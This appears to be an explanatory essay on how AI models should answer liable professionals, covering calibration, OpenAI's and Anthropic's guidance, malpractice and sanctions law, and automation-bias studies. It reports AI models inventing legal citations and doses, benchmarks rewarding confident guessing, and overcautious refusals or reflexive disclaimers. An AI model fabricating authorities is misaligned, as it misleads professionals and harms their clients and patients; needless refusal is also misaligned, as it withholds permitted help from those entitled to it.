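# How an AI should answer a professional who will be liable for acting on the answer

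## A professional, a hard question and a model that may be wrong

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and auditors now ask these models questions from their own work. Unlike most users, they can judge part of the answer themselves, and they are legally or professionally responsible for acting on it. An accountable expert is a trained professional in this position.

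A model should simply answer easy questions. The difficulty starts at the edge of its competence, where it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and its fluency does not show which. There it can refuse, hedge, give a partial answer with sources, or refer the professional to someone better placed to answer. The best choice for her depends partly on how well the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, and partly on what she does after reading the reply.

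### Two cases

Both of the following cases are fictional, and the drug, the disorder and the statute have no names because nothing turns on them.

A generalist on a hospital ward has a patient who needs a blood thinner but has failing kidneys and a rare clotting disorder. She knows how to prescribe the drug for ordinary patients but not how to dose it for this one, so she asks the model. She cannot tell from the wording of the reply whether the dose it gives has any basis.

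A litigator has a brief due the next morning. Her client's position depends on whether a new statute applies to conduct that took place before it came into force, and no appeal court has decided the point. She asks the model whether the statute applies.

The generalist's question and the litigator's involve different kinds of uncertainty. Some specialist may well know how to dose the generalist's patient, in which case the model lacks knowledge that someone else can supply. But nobody knows how an appeal court will rule on the litigator's statute. Even a model with access to every judgment ever written should still be unsure, and a colleague could offer the litigator a better argument but not the answer.

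### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

Training teaches a model to produce likely text. Dosing recommendations and legal citations follow forms that appear in many documents, so the model learns those forms well. But the dose for one rare combination of conditions may appear in only a handful of documents, or in none. The model can still produce a dose, because a number followed by the right unit is likely text whether or not any source supports that number. A junior colleague who was guessing would probably hesitate, but the model's prose is equally smooth with or without a source behind it, unless its developer has trained it to signal doubt.

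The way developers test models makes this worse. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", as The Decoder explains in its report on OpenAI's research. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and on 20 of them the model has only a one-in-four chance of being right. If it guesses on those 20 instead of leaving them blank, it will on average score five points more and make 15 false statements. A developer who picks the higher-scoring model will therefore pick the one that guesses.

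Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, and it is also not quite enough by itself. Imagine three models that each answer the same 20 dosing questions and each get 15 right:

- Model A states 90% confidence on ten answers, of which nine are right, and 60% on the other ten, of which six are right.
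- Model B states 75% confidence on all twenty.
- Model C states 95% confidence on all twenty.

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated on this set, and C is overconfident by 20 percentage points. But only A helps a busy doctor decide what to check. If she looks up the ten answers that A marked at 60%, she finds four of its five errors. If she looks up ten of B's answers, she has to choose them at random and can expect to find two or three errors. C's figures would lead her to expect one error in twenty, so she might reasonably check nothing. A model's stated confidence therefore has to match its success rate overall, and it also has to be higher for the answers that are more likely to be right.

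### Four things the model can do

In a refusal, the model does not give the substance asked for, either because a rule forbids it or because the model does not know the answer. The second kind of refusal is called abstention. In the dosing case, a refusal would tell the generalist that the model can't give a dose for this patient. Unless the reply also gives the reason, she cannot tell whether a rule blocked the answer, in which case another tool might provide it, or the model did not know.

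Hedging means giving an answer and stating how uncertain it is. Here the AI would give a dose and add that the adjustment for the kidneys is fairly reliable, while its estimate of the clotting disorder's effect is close to a guess.

A sourced partial answer includes only what identified sources support and lists what it leaves open. The model would quote anything in the drug's official labelling about kidney function, cite the passage, and report that it found nothing on the disorder. It would not work out a dose that accounts for both.

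Escalation means passing the question, or the decision on it, to a specialist, a colleague or another reviewer. The model might tell the generalist to ring the haematologist on call, and it might draft the question to her with the patient's results attached. In hospital software with the right connections, the model could send the message itself.

Real replies often mix these. A model can hedge on the dose and tell her whom to ring in the same paragraph.

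### Two rates that should both go up

Whether a reply was correct is a separate question from whether it helped the expert make a better decision. Researchers can measure its effect on her decision by having her answer a case alone, showing her the model's answer, and then recording her final choice.

Suppose the generalist works through ten cases in this way. In four, she was wrong at first and the model was right. She switched to the model's answer in three, so her adoption rate is 75%. In another four, she was right and the model was wrong. She kept her answer in two, so her resistance rate is 50%. Papers usually call these rates RAIR and RSR. In the last two cases she and the model agreed, correctly in one and incorrectly in the other, so those cases count toward neither rate.

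She and the model would each have got five of the ten right alone. Together they got six. The table compares this with other ways she could have used the same ten answers.

| What the generalist does | Adoption rate | Resistance rate | Final answers right, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| Always follows the model | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| As in the example | 75% | 50% | 6 |
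| Always recognises which answer is right | 100% | 100% | 9 |

Always following the model and always ignoring it give equal results, so the professional gains only by telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A good reply should therefore raise both the rate at which she adopts right answers and the rate at which she resists wrong ones. This is hard because a more persuasive tone also makes wrong answers more convincing, so adoption rises and resistance falls. Putting the same warning on every answer has the opposite effect. Both rates can rise together only if the reply contains something that differs between right and wrong answers, such as a confidence level that tracks accuracy or a source she can open and read.

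The total score can also hide a problem as models improve. If the model were right in seven of the eight disagreements, the generalist would get eight answers out of ten right by always following it, compared with two on her own. Her resistance rate would still be zero. She would be liable for the wrong answer in the remaining disagreement, a case she had right before she asked the model.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

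OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do. In the company's own tests from March 2026, overall compliance for its later GPT-5 models was in the mid-to-high 80s. The Spec governs what the model writes, while separate usage policies cover how people, including those at a hospital or law firm, should use the products.

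As a rule of thumb, OpenAI (2025), in the version of 27 October 2025, asks the model to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". This matters more when the model is more uncertain or a wrong answer could do more damage, and the model should state its doubts more explicitly when the stakes are high. The words "or should" mean that the model should include a caveat even if the litigator, at midnight with a brief to file, may be inclined to skim past it.

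OpenAI then ranks five outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Much of this ranking is hard to dispute, and the section on refusal covers how it fares when tested, but it leaves out a good deal as guidance for the two cases. It orders the replies without showing how much better one is than the next, so it does not settle how likely an answer must be to be right before the model should risk giving it. A hedged reply may rank second or fourth depending on whether it is right, and the model has to choose its reply before anyone knows. The ranking also has no place for a sourced partial answer or for escalation. Because it grades replies rather than the decisions they lead to, it puts a hedged right answer second even if the hedge leads the generalist to discard the answer.

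In the Spec's worked examples, a confident wrong solution to a hard mathematics problem is a violation, and so is a reply that the question is too hard. An honest report of a failed attempt is only a minor issue. When a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, naming a common painkiller is a violation, and so is a bare "I can't answer that". The compliant reply asks for the name on the label. OpenAI evidently did not want models to decline to answer just because it was easier. It also asked them to express doubt in ordinary language ("I think", "I'm not sure") and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer requests them, so the generalist would have had to ask for a number to get one.

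A separate provision covers regulated advice on matters such as law, medicine and finance. The model should inform the user without giving "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". It should add a short disclaimer that it is not a professional, recommend licensed help where appropriate, or both. In the medical example, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The compliant reply explains the typical cause, lists others, and suggests seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. A one-line diagnosis violates the provision, as does a flat refusal to discuss a stock in the investment example.

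Both of these examples involve lay people. The provision is circular when applied to the generalist, because she is the licensed professional it recommends. The phrase "when appropriate" gives the model some room to take this into account. But OpenAI placed the provision at what it calls developer level, so a company building a product on the model can switch it off with an explicit instruction and an ordinary user cannot. A hospital's software supplier could turn it off for every doctor on the ward, but the generalist could not do so by telling a consumer chatbot that she is a doctor. The guidance on uncertainty sits at the lowest level, where context alone can override it.

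OpenAI has revised the Spec since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update of 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A larger revision on 29 October 2026 arranged the document around five values: keeping faith with what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and that care includes following relevant professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. The general duty to disclose uncertainty therefore remains, but it is less clear whether the specific rules do. The October release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions that OpenAI adjusted some behavioural defaults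 and retired most of its detailed style guidance, but it does not list them. Neither that note nor the August one mentions the five-step ranking, the advice against percentages or the provision on regulated advice, so it is safest to read all three as OpenAI's wording of October 2025, which may or may not still be in force.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations all point the same way, so the examples fail to teach the model or the reader what to do when considerations conflict. If this is right, the revision falls short of a standard that OpenAI set seven months earlier, when it described its examples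 as often using a hard prompt near an important decision boundary.

The older dizziness example has the same weakness. Almost nobody would defend diagnosing a stranger from one sentence, so the example does little to show where the boundary is. A hard example would have a qualified doctor asking for a dose, a model that is perhaps 70% likely to be right, and a specialist who won't call back for an hour. The duty to be useful would then conflict with the duty to avoid harm, and a reader could learn from how OpenAI resolves the conflict.

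One passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec does bear on experts. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that only follows instructions literally and against one that risks paternalism by substituting its own judgment for the user's. The model should raise information or consequences the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to her. For the litigator, that would mean clearly warning her that the point is undecided, then giving her the help she asked for.

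### What Anthropic asks of its models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes a different approach in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document used in training that mostly sets out values and reasons instead of rules. Askell and colleagues write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" from Anthropic's point of view, and that the risks of excessive caution are as real as the risks of harm. They accept that not helping is sometimes right despite its downsides. On this view, refusing to give the generalist a dose needs justification just as giving one does, because she still has to treat her patient.

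The constitution also warns against defensive habits. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this did the person no good, Claude might learn that "covering myself" matters more to it than what the person needs. It could then act the same way in quite different situations. Askell and colleagues present this as Anthropic's current understanding of how training generalises, so it is a reason for caution more than a settled finding.

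They describe good help as a brilliant friend who has a doctor's or a lawyer's knowledge, speaks frankly instead of giving "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability", and knows when to refer someone on and to whom. This suits a lay person better than an accountable expert. The generalist already has a doctor's knowledge, and the liability that matters most to her is her own. She lacks one specific piece of specialist knowledge, or the name of somebody who has it. The part about referral still applies to her, because a referral is good help when it gets her closer to an answer. If it only spares the model from answering, the model is protecting itself.

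OpenAI's provision on regulated advice is close to the kind of rule that Askell and colleagues warn about. OpenAI defends explicit policies partly by arguing that a model sees only the current conversation. The model rarely knows the user's full situation, what she will do with the answer or what safeguards exist around her, and a written rule at least makes its behaviour predictable. Askell and colleagues argue that rules fail in cases their writers did not foresee, and a disclaimer telling a doctor to consult a doctor is a fair example. But they also hold that rules make most sense where errors are serious enough to make predictability critical, and the dose of a blood thinner may be such a case. Anthropic mentions separate, more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, which Claude should put ahead of general helpfulness. The two companies may therefore be closer on the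 dosing question than the tone of their documents suggests.

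## What the professional is liable for, and whether liability makes people check

One argument for letting the model answer the generalist freely is that the dose is her responsibility. She will sign the prescription, and if the patient is harmed, a court will examine her conduct, not the model's. Someone who expects to be held liable for a decision has good reason to check it first, so a wrong answer from the model should do little damage. The argument depends on what professionals are liable for, who else might have to pay, and whether people who face liability do check.

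### Negligence in medicine

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused an injury. Courts judge breach against the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent member of the profession, so a doctor whose sensible decision turned out badly has not breached the duty.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, sets out how English courts judge medical negligence. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Since *Bolitho* (1997), a court can reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. Following national guidelines usually gives a doctor a strong defence, and she has to explain any departure from them.

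If the generalist gave the dose that the model suggested and her patient bled, her lawyer would look for experts willing to testify that responsible doctors would have chosen that dose. She would have a good defence if a haematologist would have recommended the same dose, wherever she got the number. But the model's suggestion would hardly help her if nobody could connect the dose to any evidence.

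In the United States, lay juries usually decide whether a doctor was negligent, after hearing from each side's hired experts. According to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide many judges, approved its first restatement of malpractice law in May 2024. The restatement moved the standard for negligence away from customary practice alone and towards reasonable care. If AI tools prove useful and most doctors adopt them, juries may come to expect doctors to use them.

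A doctor could face a claim for ignoring an AI's good advice as well as for following its bad advice. Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics that not using AI "could be seen as negligent", while relying on it too heavily may be careless. The legal scholar Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use diagnostic machines that clearly outperform them.

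Berz disagrees, at least for England. The test in negligence law is what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on, and a doctor can't tell from a good average score whether to trust the output for the patient in front of her. Berz argues that she has a duty to use or follow an AI only when an institution has endorsed it and she has enough information about both the tool and the particular output to make an informed judgment. A consumer chatbot meets neither condition. So if the generalist asks one about her patient, her legal risk comes almost entirely from following it when it is wrong. This changes if her hospital has validated the model and built it into the prescribing software.

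Court decisions offer little guidance so far. In October 2025 Srivastava said there had been no documented American malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim. Researchers writing in 2026 were still using hypothetical cases to predict what courts would do.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who used an AI

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each read one version of a story in which an AI recommends either the standard 900 mg or a nonstandard 4,500 mg of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the patient is harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

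Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, ran the experiment again in 2023 and 2024. They added German adults and German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court itself appoints. The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose that the patient received. (For German doctors who followed nonstandard advice, the published text has 60.07, an evident misprint for 6.07.)

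| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 sample, the AI's agreement raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. In the 2023 study, the AI's agreement still raised the rating among Americans, but by only 0.42 points, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. The size of the drop is uncertain because the second study used a different survey panel and slightly different wording.

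The study by Tobia and colleagues bears on what a doctor learns from the threat of a lawsuit. Every patient in the story is harmed, so the AI's advice was wrong when the doctor followed it and right when the doctor rejected it. As the researchers point out, participants judged the doctors who followed wrong advice more reasonable than those who rejected right advice.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a similar penalty in radiology. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. The share was half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

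Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. Some learned how often a bleed is present in scans that this AI marks as clear. Among those who read that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information lowered the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks jurors tend to assume that an AI is always right until someone tells them otherwise. A model's stated error rate may therefore affect court judgments as well as clinical decisions.

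The researchers then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected how many people sided with the patient. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled an AI that had correctly flagged a bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she had first read it without the AI and then again with it. The study appeared in Nature Health in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

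The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both versions, but the versions differed in whether there was evidence that she had formed her own view first. The generalist could create similar evidence by writing down her provisional dose and her reasons before she asks the model, though none of these experiments tested a chatbot.

In the chemotherapy story, the AI had all the relevant approvals and the hospital used it routinely, so jurors might be much less forgiving of a doctor who followed a general chatbot on her phone. The participants also read short summaries, heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate. Most real claims settle before reaching a jury, although both sides settle with a likely verdict in mind.

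### The lawyer's duty to verify

The litigator's exposure is different. A court may well punish her for citing a case that doesn't exist, but it won't punish her for losing an arguable point about whether the new statute applies to earlier conduct.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), in the Southern District of New York. Lawyers for a man suing an airline over a knee injury filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The lawyers stood by the decisions even after their opponents could not find them. Judge Kevin Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm, and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping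 role" over the accuracy of what they file.

The American Bar Association, the largest American lawyers' organisation, applied the profession's general duties to AI tools in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and how much they should check its output depends on the tool and the task. Using a model to generate ideas may require less checking than using it to find legal authorities.

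By 2026 the penalties had grown. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in one side's briefs. It ordered two Tennessee lawyers to pay $15,000 each, as well as double costs and their opponents' legal fees, which UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) puts at more than $30,000. When the judges asked whether they had used AI, the lawyers would not answer. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court made no express finding that AI had produced the citations. The court did not need one, because a lawyer must have "read and verified" every citation, wherever it came from.

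The Sixth Circuit also quoted an earlier case's observation that AI tools are more likely to invent authorities when few or no real ones support what the user has asked for. The litigator is asking about a point that no appeal court has decided, so a model is likely to invent authority for it.

Professionals still have a duty to check the output when they buy a better product. In January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania imposed a $4,000 sanction on a lawyer over eight fake citations. According to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026), the citations came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that the judge also made a second lawyer share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a lesson to others.

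Accountants and consultants answer to clients and regulators in a similar way. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 after an academic found invented references in its report to the Australian government on a system for penalising welfare recipients. The report also included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that the team had used an OpenAI model. The government recovered the money without a lawsuit, and the firm's reputation suffered.

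### What may fall on the developer

If a dose the model recommended injures the patient, she might also try to sue the company that built the model. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, in many cases without proof of carelessness. American courts have not settled how far product liability covers software or the incorrect statements it produces.

An American rule called the learned intermediary doctrine could protect the developer. A company that makes a prescription drug or medical device generally meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell them. Medical Economics notes that physicians would still bear much of the risk under this doctrine even if AI devices carried better labels. A chatbot's developer could argue by analogy that the generalist was the intermediary. The analogy is weaker if the developer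 never told her what she needed to know about the model's errors, because the doctrine depends on an adequate warning.

Disclaimers may also help developers legally, though they do nothing for the generalist. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* reports little precedent for holding the organisations behind language models liable, partly because many models include disclaimers or tell users to consult a professional.

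European law is about to become less favourable to developers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts may presume a defect where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The developer cannot exclude this liability by contract or reduce it by showing that a doctor was also at fault.

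The directive would still leave gaps in both running cases. It covers injury, property damage and some loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so a client who lost a lawsuit could not claim under it. Information as such also does not count as a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because a health tip in it told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could compare its model's wrong dose to that tip. The patient would reply that the fault lies in the software that generated the dose. No court has yet ruled on this question under the new directive.

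The prominent American suits against AI companies involve members of the public. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, the maker of a companion chatbot, after a teenager's suicide, and the parties later agreed to settle. In August 2025 the parents of another teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. These cases could help establish that a chatbot is a product. They are less relevant to a trained professional who was supposed to judge the reply, because a developer can argue that she should have caught the error.

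### The argument from the expert's responsibility

With the law in view, the argument at the start of this section can be put more exactly:

1. The accountable expert can judge whether the answer is right.
2. Because she is liable, she will check it before she acts.
3. If a wrong answer gets past her, the harm falls on her.
4. Therefore the model may answer her freely, even when it might be wrong.

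If all of this were true, the model would be like someone lending a climbing guidebook to an experienced climber who knows the sport, will test the holds, and is risking her own life. By not answering, the model would be withholding help from an adult who had accepted the risk.

### Can she judge the answer?

The generalist can judge part of the reply. She would notice a dose ten times too high, and she knows that failing kidneys usually call for a lower dose. But if the reply gives a plausible number, she can't tell from her training whether it accounts for the clotting disorder.

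The litigator is in a better position because she can look up each case, read it, and see whether it supports the proposition. She cannot check a prediction about how an appeal court will rule, but she knows it is a prediction. A professional's ability to judge a reply therefore varies from sentence to sentence, and can't be inferred from a general fact such as the user being a lawyer.

Better models can be harder for a professional to check, because her own judgment becomes a poorer test of their answers. Berz cites Microsoft's report that its diagnostic system reached up to 85% accuracy on case studies where experienced doctors scored less than a quarter as high. On cases like those, a doctor who overruled the system whenever she disagreed would mostly be rejecting correct answers, but she would still be responsible for the decision.

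A professional's judgment might also weaken with disuse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a colonoscopy study in which doctors' unassisted detection of adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. Even so, it is reason enough for a developer to hesitate before assuming that today's experts will check AI answers as well in five years.

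### Will she check it?

In the best-known experiment on this, Dratsch and colleagues (2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group classified correctly.

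| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the machine's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many right as the inexperienced ones, but still fewer than half. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough regard to evidence against it. The radiologists were reading images in their own field, so in principle they could judge the answer.

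The radiologists in the experiment always saw a suggestion, so the figures don't show how well they would have done on the same mammograms alone. No patient's treatment depended on their answers, either. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single or limited studies and cannot establish how large or lasting the effect is. Sánchez's review also includes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy, so knowing about the danger is apparently not enough to avoid it.

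*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, under conditions that gave them more reason to be suspicious. Each saw 21 written cases with a diagnosis and a recommendation from a language model, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants gained or lost points for each decision and learned straight afterwards whether the recommendation had been right.

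Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, even though they had watched the system fail repeatedly. They could tell right recommendations from wrong ones to some extent, since they rejected only about 16% of the right ones. They also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations on average, so doubt did not reliably lead to rejection. Most participants were judging diagnoses that a doctor would normally make, and losing points is a much weaker penalty than a lawsuit. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that a hedge works simply by making the reader less trusting.

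Not every group of professionals tends to accept AI suggestions. A 2025 study of 223 dermatologists found that they relied little on AI. This protects patients from wrong suggestions, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the dermatologists were checking, since ignoring every suggestion would also protect patients from the wrong ones.

Lawyers face real liability for what they file in court, yet some still file fake citations. UIC Law Library counts 367 federal cases in 2025 that dealt with AI-made fabrications and similar errors, and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. That is over twice the average quarterly rate of the year before, almost three years after the much-publicised *Mata* decision. Lawyers' use of AI grew over the same period, and nobody knows how many filings with AI help were accurate, so the share of careless lawyers may have fallen. But the figures show that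 a clear duty and a public penalty are not enough to make every professional check.

### Does being accountable reduce automation bias?

The best experimental evidence that responsibility makes people check comes from *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000). Students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. Those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying too much on the aid.

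The effect of accountability held up less well with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, ran a similar experiment with airline pilots and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, whichever group they were in. A sense of responsibility may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. A doctor already knows that patients can sue, so reminding her in every reply may also have little effect.

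Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed the wider research and found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People are most likely to think self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. When they know what the audience wants to hear, they often shift their views towards it. People who must explain how they reached a decision also tend to weigh the evidence more evenly than people judged only on the outcome.

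The lawyer's duty to read what she cites meets most of these conditions. It covers how she works, a breach counts even if her client would have won anyway, and the judge can look up the cases. If she has the time, the sensible way to protect herself is to read the cases, which is also how she would catch the model's mistakes.

Malpractice law does this less well. Liability is supposed to depend on whether the doctor's process was reasonable, but a claim follows only when a patient has been harmed, and in the United States a lay jury judges the doctor. If the mock jurors are a fair guide, she looks worst when she overrules an AI that turns out to be right. Fear of liability could then push her to defer to the AI, which would raise her adoption rate by lowering her resistance rate. Froomkin and colleagues anticipated this "tort-induced over-reliance on machine learning" in 2019.

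The double-reading result suggests that jurors give doctors credit for independent judgment, so a hospital could protect its doctors in court by asking them to record their own answer before they see the model's. This would also give them something to compare the model's answer with. Medical Economics similarly advises doctors to note when an AI tool informed their thinking and to write down why they disagreed with it. None of this shows how much real liability changes what doctors do with a chatbot's answer, and experimenters can only imitate the threat of a lawsuit.

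### Who bears the harm?

The claim that the harm falls on the expert is the weakest part of the argument. If the dose is wrong, the patient bleeds or has a clot. The generalist may be sued, but a payment years later does not undo a stroke, and her insurer may well pay it. Medical Economics quotes Srivastava as saying that The Doctors Company has no exclusion for AI and would still defend a doctor in such a claim.

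A lawyer's errors can also hurt the client, because a court can end a case over them whether or not the client knew. In an Oregon dispute over a family winery, lawyers filed briefs with 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*, the judge permanently dismissed the claim, which sought $12 million. The judge also noted evidence, however, that the client had probably drafted the briefs with AI herself. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case over a lawyer's false AI citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

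Merely agreeing to be responsible doesn't entitle the generalist to accept a risk on her patient's behalf. The patient might accept it himself if someone told him, but he may never learn that a chatbot helped choose his dose. The legal scholar Sara Gerke told Medical Economics that American informed consent law does not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases.

The model should weigh how answering and not answering are each likely to affect the patient, and should not assume that the doctor's licence settles the matter. It need not refuse, since an unhelpful reply can leave the patient with a worse dose than a doubtful answer would have. A licensed doctor is more likely than a lay person to understand a technical caveat, follow up a source, or spot an absurd number, so the model can reasonably tell her more. When it does, it should also give her what she needs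 to check the answer.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the public and the courts can blame the nearest human operator, even if she had little control over the failure. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology instead.

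In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) described accidents involving generative AI to 199 American mock jurors and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the company that had deployed the system, the person using it, and the AI itself. Of the jurors, 36% put some of the blame on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault in law, and asked the jurors to divide the blame again.

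Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the company, but much of it went to the user or the victim. Depending on how the researchers calculated it, this happened in between 27% and 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI. That range is too wide to show how common the shift is, and stories about a fake kidnapping or lost data differ from hospital work. But the user's share could rise simply because the AI was no longer a candidate for blame, even though participants had learned nothing new about what the user did.

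Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then recover full compensation from any one of them, which would help victims but might hurt professionals. For example, a jury might put 20% of the fault for a patient's $100,000 injury on a careless doctor, 80% on the developer and none on the patient. If the doctor and developer each paid only their own share, the doctor would owe $20,000. Under the proposal, the patient could demand all $100,000 from the doctor, who would then have to try to recover $80,000 from the developer.

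Courts have been inconsistent in how they treat lawyers who played a small part in such a failure. The Oregon judge ordered the local lawyer in the winery case to pay about $14,000. The lawyer told a newspaper that he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the briefs, but, as UIC Law Library explains, the court found that he had wilfully failed to take the meaningful part that its rules require of local counsel. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over false AI citations, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

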